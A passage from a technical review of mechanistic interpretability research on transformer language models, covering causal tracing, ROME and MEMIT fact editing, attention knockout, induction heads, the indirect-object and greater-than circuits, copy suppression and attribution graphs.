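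A second site with strong effects appeared at the final position in the last layers, as expected, since restoring the very last state there reproduces the clean prediction exactly. Attention outputs mattered more here than at the subject. Restoring ten of them around layer 32 raised the probability of the correct answer by about 8 points, to 16.5%. For the Space Needle prompt, this is consistent with MLPs retrieving the fact at "le" around layers 15 to 20 and attention heads copying it to "of" about ten layers later.

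Some prompts differ from the average. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive state is at "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is at "Mitsubishi". In both cases the first word of the name is enough to determine the answer. In a prompt about a musician's instrument, no state within the name has much effect, and the model seems to predict "piano" largely from the word "performing".

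GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX showed a similar pair of sites, but attention in the first few layers had a more visible effect at the last subject token. In Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more than the MLPs at that token, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025).

### Rewriting a fact at the subject

From these traces, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that each MLP in the middle layers takes in a vector that identifies the subject and adds memorised properties of that subject. They proposed that attention in the upper layers then copies the accumulated sum to the final position. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, changing the weights of a single layer should be enough to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, however the question is worded. They developed Rank-One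 Model Editing (ROME) to test this.

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP as a linear associative memory, an old idea in which one matrix stores many pairs of vectors. The words "key" and "value" now refer to a whole layer instead of one neuron. The key k is the full list of neuron coefficients that the layer computes for a subject, and the value v is the layer's full output. A matrix W stores the pairs if Wk ≈ v for each of them. To insert a new pair (k\*, v\*), ROME finds the matrix Ŵ that maps k\* exactly to v\* and has the smallest possible squared error on the old pairs. The solution is

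Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the old keys. Nobody has a list of those, so the researchers estimated C, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, as intended. Any other key k receives the same correction, v\* − Wk\*, scaled by

[(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk] / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

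The matrix C keeps this fraction small for unrelated subjects. Suppose each key has only two entries. The first is large for nearly all text and the second is rarely active, so C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. If the new key k\* is (1, 1) and an unrelated key is (1, 0), then C⁻¹k\* is (0.01, 1), and the unrelated key receives 0.01/1.01 of the correction, or about 1%. If C were the identity matrix, the unrelated key would receive half.

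To find the key for the Space Needle, ROME runs the model on several short texts that end with the name and averages the coefficients at the last token, "le". To find the value, it uses gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes "Paris" likely after the prompt. The search penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the landmark as a tower.

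Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL to insert 7,500 false facts, testing them one at a time. An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. It should also work when the question is reworded, and it should not change the model's answers about similar subjects. For example, an edit that places one Seattle landmark in another city should not change the model's answers about where other Seattle landmarks are.

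| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one MLP layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to other subjects, and restricted fine-tuning often failed on reworded prompts. ROME largely avoided both problems. Its edits worked best at the last subject token, and their success on reworded prompts peaked at layer 18, within the range identified by causal tracing. But the two fine-tuning methods worked best at layers 1 and 0, so the best place for an edit depends partly on the method.

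The researchers also tried editing attention weights at layer 33, near the late site. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model completed the original sentence with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still described the tower as a symbol of France. The ROME-edited model called it the symbol of Rome. This supports the hypothesis that the early site retrieves facts about the subject and the late site chooses the next word. However, ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

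*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME, the same group's earlier method, to many facts and layers at once. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, tracing pointed to the MLPs in layers 3 to 8. The extended method, MEMIT, first finds the residual stream vector that layer 8 would need for each new fact, then makes each of these layers supply part of the difference. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of it, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, which spreads the change about evenly. After 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied once per fact. Its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed (26.6%, against 27.0% before), whereas repeated use of ROME reduced it to 0.9%. MEMIT's success fits better with a memory built up across several layers than with a fact stored in one place.

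### How the answer reaches the final position

An edit can show that a vector written at the subject is enough to change the answer, but not that the original fact was stored in the edited weights. Hase and colleagues later changed facts by editing layers other than those that tracing had identified. Because of that discrepancy, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how information about a fact moves through the model. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, it used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

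Their main tool, attention knockout, stops one position from attending to another. A head gets its attention weights by applying softmax to a score for each token, so setting a score to minus infinity gives that token a weight of zero. If a head at "of" had weights of 0.5 on "le", 0.3 on "city" and 0.2 on "of" itself, blocking "le" would change them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Unlike causal tracing, which identifies states that can restore an answer, knockout identifies the layers at which one position needs direct access to another. Because information could still pass between the two positions in a neighbouring layer, the researchers blocked the connection in nine consecutive layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

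Blocking the final position from attending to the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is in the city of"), lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this drop peaked in earlier layers. So the final position, "of" in this example, seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject. The subject's information arrived in the same range of layers when some of the relation's words came before the subject in the prompt.

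Part of the 60% is unrelated to facts, because GPT-style models rely heavily on the first token of any text, whatever that token is, and blocking it alone makes their predictions considerably worse. When the first token stayed accessible, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%. Within the subject, the last token mattered most, as in causal tracing. The prediction usually stayed the same when the final position could attend to that token but to no other part of the name.

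Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the last subject token contains. They took the 50 top-ranked tokens and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Averaging the raw embeddings of the name's tokens gave a share of only 4.1%, so most of this information came from the layers.

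The researchers call this process subject enrichment, and it depends mostly on the early MLPs. Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs reduced the share of related tokens at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. However, the share measures association more than knowledge. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

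The correct answer is often far down this list. Geva and colleagues looked for extraction events, layers in which the attention output at the final position ranked the model's eventual answer first. They found at least one for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3% when they applied the same test to MLP outputs. The answers that attention extracted ranked about 1,000th on average at the last subject token. For example, "Seattle" might rank about 1,000th at "le" and first in the attention output at "of".

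"Copied forward" is too simple a description, because the matrix that a head applies to what it reads can contain part of the fact. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the weights of some head directly linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. For instance, one head in layer 37 maps "iPod" to "Apple". These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The 30.2% is a rough figure, because the check applied the heads to raw token embeddings, while in normal use they receive enriched vectors. It is still evidence against the view that MLPs alone hold the facts.

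The heads depended on enrichment. When the researchers gave them subject vectors from early layers, extraction events became up to 50% less frequent. Using early-layer vectors at the other positions reduced extraction less. In the Space Needle prompt, the name seems to need more processing than the other words before attention can use it.

### Several partial answers that add up

An extraction event still occurred in 30.2% of prompts when the subject's tokens were blocked. Some information may have leaked through other positions, but the relation alone also limits the plausible answers. After "is in the city of", for example, a few large cities are plausible whatever the landmark.

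Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that models recall facts by adding separate contributions from the subject and the relation. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B and 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. They refined direct logit attribution to separate the contributions. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so its effect on a logit can be split into one part per token. This shows how much of a head's support for "Italy" comes from "Colosseum" and how much from "country".

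Some heads take their information almost entirely from the subject. They write the same attributes whatever the question, so on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the logit of "basketball". Other heads take theirs from the relation and raise the logits of many countries, without favouring the right one. Some heads do both. Together, the MLP layers at the final position also raise the logits of many answers that fit the relation.

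None of these has to produce the answer alone. In an invented version of the Space Needle prompt with three candidate tokens, the subject and the relation each contribute as follows.

| Token | Added by subject | Added by relation | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2 | 2 | 4 | 79% |
| tower | 2 | 0 | 2 | 11% |
| Paris | 0 | 2 | 2 | 11% |

"Seattle" and "tower" would tie at 47% if only the subject contributed, and "Seattle" would tie with "Paris" if only the relation did. Pythia-2.8B's real rankings show a similar pattern. For the Colosseum prompt, it ranked "Italy" first, then "Albania", which fits the relation, and "Rome", which fits the subject.

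Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These figures leave out several components that worked against the answer. The mix depended heavily on the question. For countries, cutting the direct path from the relation heads to the logits increased the loss (the penalty for assigning the right answer a low probability) by 710%, and cutting the path from the subject heads increased it by 250%. For athletes' sports, cutting the path from the subject heads increased the loss by only 17%, and cutting the path from the MLPs increased it by 483%.

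These shares compare the answer's logit with the average over the vocabulary. Comparing it with another token's logit would point to different layers depending on the token, even for the same prompt. The MLPs raise the logits of "France" and "Italy" by about the same amount, so they do little to decide between the two. That choice depends mainly on information from the subject. The components that respond to the relation matter more for the choice between "Italy" and "Rome".

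Chughtai and colleagues also disagree with Geva and colleagues about how the model selects the right fact. In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation reaches the final position first and acts as a query that determines what the heads extract from the subject. If so, the heads' attention should depend on the question. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that clearly behave this way, all involving countries. Addition can do much of the selecting without a query, because attributes that fit only the subject gain nothing from the relation. However, the dataset is small and consists mostly of common categories such as sports and countries, where the relation greatly narrows the options.

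The route can also be less direct than from "le" to "of". In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one head in layer 26 attended only to the relation, yet favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the name, the head produced the same set of sports for every player. Evidently, some information about the player had first moved to the relation's tokens, where the head picked it up.

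### Inside the lookup

None of these accounts explains how the MLPs at the subject map a name to a fact. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this neuron by neuron. They chose a narrow task, naming the sport played by each of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, and again used Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers.

The Google DeepMind team first reduced the model to the parts it needs to recall a player's sport. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and a few attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, carry it to the final position. The team multiplied that head's weights by the unembedding to get a linear readout of the three sports. Applied to the last name token, this readout identified the sport correctly for about 90% of the players at layer 6 and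 98% at layer 16. It worked nearly as well when the model received only the player's name, so the lookup doesn't depend on a question about sport.

Also removing attention from layer 2 onward made little difference to the lookup, and the readout still reached 85% at layer 6. This strongly supports retrieval at the subject, at least for athletes, and places it in the lowest quarter of the model's layers. The team had kept only players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, which probably included some lucky guesses.

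A lookup of this kind needs the nonlinear function in the MLP. When it reaches layer 2, the name is roughly a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. Any linear score f on such sums satisfies

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

Jordan and Duncan both played basketball. If f gives both a high score for basketball, it must also give a high score to at least one of the two made-up names. A neuron can avoid this by computing ReLU(m + j − 1), where m is 1 if the first name is Michael and j is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for every other combination. The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each detect some set of full names in this way and write out everything the model has memorised about them.

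The experiments contradicted the idea that each neuron did the whole job. If it did, the five MLP layers would work independently of one another, but accuracy fell when the team cut the connections between them. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about a person. But when the team removed neurons one at a time, the effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan were almost uncorrelated, except between two facts whose answers were both years.

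The last test measured how far a neuron responds to a combination of names beyond what the separate names explain. For a neuron's activation E, the measure is

E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(neither)

This measure is 1 for an ideal "and" neuron and 0 for a neuron that only adds up its inputs. For the neurons that feed the head in layer 16, typically only about 23% of the "and" response arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had mostly combined the names.

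The Google DeepMind team then considered a two-stage lookup, in which early MLPs scramble each full name into a nearly unique code with no trace of the sport, and later MLPs map the codes to sports. In that case, a classifier trained on the residual stream to predict the sport should do no better than chance until the second stage begins. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. A weaker version, in which the two stages overlap, remains possible but is very hard to test. The team concluded that it had mostly failed to explain how these layers work.

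It did find one neuron, in layer 5, that resembles a readable memory. The neuron is more active on the names of baseball players than on those of other athletes, and it raises the logit of "baseball" through the head in layer 16. Removing it increased the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which is a clear effect but far from erasing the fact. In ordinary text, the neuron also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

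## Answers selected by circuits of attention heads

In the athletes' task, attention heads only carried forward an answer that MLP layers had looked up. Often, though, the right token is already in the prompt, so the model has to select which token to copy instead of looking up an answer. Researchers have traced several of these selections to circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable task.

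Circuits give the strongest reason to think that depth matters. An attention head can use only what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so a head that depends on another head's output must be in a later layer.

### Induction heads

The simplest such circuit completes repeated text. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the circuit raises the logit of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the tokenizer splits "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" appears for the second time, an attention head at that position attends to the earlier "leys" and copies it. The paper calls this kind of head an induction head.

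To find "leys", the head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each earlier one. The dot product of query and key determines how much attention the earlier position receives. In the first layer, the key at "leys" comes from the embedding of "leys" and its position, so it doesn't encode that "urs" came just before. A query for "urs" would match the earlier "urs" instead, and copying from there would only repeat "urs".

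A previous-token head has to act first. At "leys", it attends one position back and writes information about "urs" into the residual stream. A head in a later layer can then match its query for "urs" against this information. The two heads can't be in the same layer, because all heads in a layer work from the same input, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers for this.

Olsson and colleagues tested this requirement by changing the architecture. In the altered models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

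new k(j) = σ(α) k(j) + [1 − σ(α)] k(j−1)

The model learns the number α in training, and σ(α) is always between 0 and 1. The mixture does the previous-token head's job, so one layer should now be enough. With the mixture, one-layer models did learn to use distant context to improve their predictions, which they could not do without it, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training.

The researchers measured this ability by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In ordinary models with more than one layer, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window, which for large models is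 the first 1–2% of training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified model, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

The coincidence in timing doesn't prove that induction heads cause the improvement. Models may learn at that point to combine layers in general, with induction heads as one of several results. Removing the heads is a better test, and in small models without MLP layers it eliminated almost all of the improvement from context. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models.

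The previous-token head need not contribute directly to the answer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined a two-layer model that had learned to copy labels from its context. Removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and inputs unchanged, reduced accuracy from 99.99% to 99.98%. Direct logit attribution would therefore attribute almost none of the prediction to the first layer, although the second layer depends on it.

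### Choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a longer chain of attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

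They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but the right name's average probability was 49%, since words other than names can also follow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model, presumably because a third word sometimes ranks first. The logit difference measures only the choice between the two names, so it doesn't show why the model predicts a name at all.

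The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The table numbers the layers from 0 to 11.

| Class of head | Number | Layers | Active at | Mainly attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | word after the first "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | second "John" | word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | final position | second "John" |
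| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | final position | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | final position | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9, 10, 11 | final position | varies |

The first three classes detect that "John" has occurred twice. The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads as before, but here their output signals that "John" is a repeat and where it first appeared. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) move this signal to the final position, where it directs the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name. Negative name movers lower that name's logit, and most of the backup name movers have little effect unless the name movers are missing.

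In ordinary activation patching, a change to a head in layer 7 also alters every later component that responds to it, so the effect can't be assigned to one connection. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to get around this. They paired each prompt with a version that has three unrelated names and therefore no repeat, and ran the model on both, saving every head's output. To test one head's connection to a particular destination, they

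1. ran the original prompt again with that head's output from the other version, keeping all other heads at their original outputs,
2. recorded what the destination would now receive, and
3. ran the original prompt once more with only the destination's input changed, letting everything after it respond.

The change in the logit difference measures how important that connection is. When the destination was the logits, only a few heads had a large effect: the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer) and the two negative name movers. When the destination was the name movers' queries, the S-inhibition heads had a large effect. Tracing two more steps back identified first the duplicate-token and induction heads, then the previous-token heads.

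Direct logit attribution, applied to single heads, finds only the end of this chain. The name movers have large positive contributions because they copy whatever they attend to. When the researchers fed a name through a name mover's weights, that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads affect the prediction mostly by changing where the name movers attend, and the method doesn't count this effect.

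Yet the S-inhibition heads largely determine which name wins. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and found two signals in them, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Let p be 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it points to the other name, and let t be 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is the original, unrelated or reversed. The logit difference is then roughly

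2.31p + 0.99t

With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The name movers copied "John" about as strongly as they had copied "Mary". So heads in layers 9 and 10 write the answer, but heads in layers 7 and 8 can reverse it without changing the name movers' weights.

### How complete the circuit is

To test whether these heads are enough, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the full model's value. Removing the four S-inhibition heads from the circuit reduced the difference to 0.24.

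A high score of this kind doesn't show that the circuit is correct. A simpler version with no backup or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Its weakness appeared only when the researchers removed further heads from both the circuit and the full model, because the full model had replacements that the simpler circuit lacked. The 26-head circuit also failed the hardest version of this test, in which the researchers chose which heads to remove to make the mismatch as large as possible. For some sets of removed heads, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

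The researchers found the backup name movers in the same way. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads in layers 9 to 11 took over. This is a case of self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. A test that removed name movers would therefore badly understate their role in normal operation.

The circuit also excludes the MLP layers, which the tests left in place. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all of them reversed the answer, with a logit difference of −1.1. The chain of heads therefore describes how the names are routed, but this routing relies on MLP processing that the study did not explain.

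### Circuits that end in MLP layers

Copying can't be the last step when the answer isn't in the prompt. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a valid ending is a two-digit number above 32. On average, the model gave valid endings 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

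Hanna and colleagues used path patching with a second prompt in which the war starts in 1701 instead of 1732, so that a patched component no longer rules out years from 02 to 32. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and copy information about it to the final position. Their output, when projected through the unembedding, favours "32" itself, a wrong answer. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then convert that output into support for later years.

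These four MLPs have different roles. Removing the start year from MLP 8's direct contribution to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while removing it from what MLP 8 passes to later MLPs lowered performance by 39%. For MLP 10, the figures were 56% and 16%. MLP 11 is the last MLP, so all of its effect is direct. It favours roughly the first 50 years after the start date, perhaps because few wars or dynasties in the training text last longer.

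The model kept about nine-tenths of its performance when only this circuit received the correct start year and the rest of the model received 1701. When the two inputs were swapped, the model preferred invalid years by 36.6 points. No single neuron in MLP 10 distinguishes later years from earlier ones for every start year, but the summed outputs of the ten most important neurons roughly do, as the memory view would predict.

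Arithmetic has a similar order. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, asked the 28-layer GPT-J questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?". They patched in outputs from a different problem, one attention or MLP layer at a time. At the final token position, attention had its strongest effects in layers 11 to 18, and MLPs in layers 19 and 20. This is consistent with the division between attention and MLP roles that Nikankin and colleagues later found in Llama-3-8B.

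A second experiment used pairs of problems with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If the late MLPs carry the answer, exchanging their outputs between the problems should have little effect. In the first experiment, the MLPs in the upper half of GPT-J at the final position had accounted for 40.2% of the combined effect of all its MLPs, on a logarithmic scale. When the answers matched, their share fell to 4.4%. The attention layers with the strongest effects stayed much the same, as expected if they carry the numbers. Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA trained for arithmetic all showed the same drop in the late MLPs' share.

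Stolfo and colleagues also ran the first experiment on other tasks. When the task was only to repeat a number from the prompt, the late MLPs' share in GPT-J was 8.7%. For factual questions it was 4.2%, and the main effect came from early MLPs at the subject's name, in line with causal tracing. In this one model, the layers and positions that matter most depend on whether the task is to copy, calculate or recall.

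### A late head that lowers a score

The negative name movers work against the right answer, which looked like a mistake. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained them by studying head 10.7 of GPT-2 small on ordinary web text. In one example, "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit. In an invented case with only these two candidates, if the logit of "love" is 1 higher than that of "war" and the head lowers it by 2, the probability of "war" rises from 27% to 73%.

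Copy suppression has to happen late, because the head's query depends on a prediction that other components have already written. McDougall and colleagues found support for this in the head's weights. When they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, the head attended most strongly to that same token for 95.72% of the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token made its logit one of the ten that the head lowered most.

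The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained. This is stronger evidence about normal use than most circuit studies offer, because the test text wasn't built from a template. The head also makes the model less overconfident, though they don't know whether training produced the head for that reason.

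On the two-name prompts, the name movers write "Mary", so the negative heads suppress "Mary". If an experimenter removes the name movers, there is less to suppress, and the negative heads stop lowering the logit difference. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation by later heads to this effect. The backup name movers compensate by attending more to "Mary" when the name movers no longer copy it.

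The two negative heads can also compensate for each other. Once head 10.7 has suppressed the name, head 11.10 adds little further suppression. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, removing head 10.7 alone raised the logit difference from 3.10 to 3.27, and removing head 11.10 alone raised it to 3.13, but removing both raised it to 4.07.

GPT-2 Medium has similar heads, and the Pythia models show a weaker form of copy suppression. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2's redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Pythia models were trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for this form of redundancy.

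### Tracing circuits one prompt at a time

Path patching takes a lot of work for each task and treats a whole head or MLP as one unit. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed a method that draws a graph of smaller parts for a single prompt. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take input from the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

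To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. A feature's effect on a later feature is then its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it adds 2 to that feature's input. The researchers call this network an attribution graph and prune it to the parts that most affect the output.

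In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows much the same sequence as the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas, together with features that promote naming a capital, leads to "Austin".

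A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested each step in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals, but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed those capital-naming features, the model produced words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

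These results are good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the prediction may not depend on that chain alone. The last layers contain a feature that lowers the logit of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely next word, much as head 10.7 does with copied words. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate confidence but aren't sure.

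Attribution graphs have serious limits, especially for questions about depth. They hold attention patterns fixed, which hides the steps that determine where a head attends. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show the central step of an induction head, which is attending to "Sally" because it follows an earlier "Aunt". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

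Cross-layer features also shorten the chains of steps in the graph. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with features confined to single layers. Seven successive "Copenhagen" features collapsed into features in layer 1. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, that the transcoder rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits. The usual penalty for having many active features can encourage this. The number of steps in a graph is therefore a poor guide to how many layers the original computation used.

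Ameisen and colleagues compared how the original and replacement models responded to the same disturbance. The responses were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes.

### The same task in larger models

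If the order of a circuit's steps matters more than their exact layers, a larger model could run the same steps at a similar fraction of its depth. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) looked for the attention head whose removal most reduced the logit difference on two-name sentences. Layers are again numbered from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Layer of top head | Logit difference before removal |
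|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 12 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 23 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 0.79 |

The top head is halfway up the stack in the two larger Pythia models, but two-thirds of the way up in the smallest. Across the Qwen models, the top head has no consistent relative depth. This evidence is limited because it covers only three sizes per family, the scores come from 20 sentences per model, and these models prefer the right name far less strongly than GPT-2 small did on Wang and colleagues' prompts.

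Despite the result for layer 0, the larger Qwen models probably don't choose the name there. A head in layer 0 receives only token embeddings, so it can't respond to a signal from other heads that "John" is a repeat. Removing layer 0's attention also reduced these models' accuracy at recalling facts to between 2% and 5%. Perhaps later layers need something from layer 0 for both tasks. Venkatesh attributes the difference to the way Qwen's heads share keys and values, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods.

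The number of heads in a circuit is also hard to compare across model sizes. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counts between 3 and 11 induction heads in models from GPT-2 small to models with about a billion parameters, including 3 in Pythia-1B. Venkatesh had to remove 22 heads from Pythia-1.4B, and 28 from Pythia-6.9B, to eliminate 80% of their performance on repeated sequences. The models differ, but much of the gap may come from the different criteria.

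*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found no significant correlation between a layer's depth and how sensitive the circuits were to that layer in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The steps may still occur in a stable order, but a fixed percentage of the stack is not a reliable way to find them.

### From a template to ordinary text

The two-name prompts came from 15 templates, filled with common first names, places and objects. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over prompts from the same template, which preserved the grammar. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in sentences of this form, but not how the model recognises that a name should come next or what these heads do in other text.

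Small changes to the sentence can make the circuit fail. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink, both names occurred twice, and the rate at which the model preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The failure supports their account, since a circuit that works by detecting repeats should have trouble when both names repeat. It also shows how much the 99.3% success rate depends on the template.

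A head's role on one prompt template may be an instance of a more general function. Head 10.7 was first described as a negative name mover, but McDougall and colleagues found that it suppresses copied words of all kinds. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in the two-name circuit and also help carry the start year in the greater-than circuit. If either head were active in ordinary text, we couldn't infer from that alone which of these tasks, if any, the model was performing.

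Hanna and colleagues also tested their circuit on prompts outside its original template. The circuit preserved 98.8% of the model's performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a similar sentence about prices. For a list of increasing years it preserved only 67.8%, but adding one more MLP and two heads raised this to 90.3%. GPT-2 small also used the circuit on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it wrongly favoured years later than 1732.

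## Context-building layers and output-forming layers

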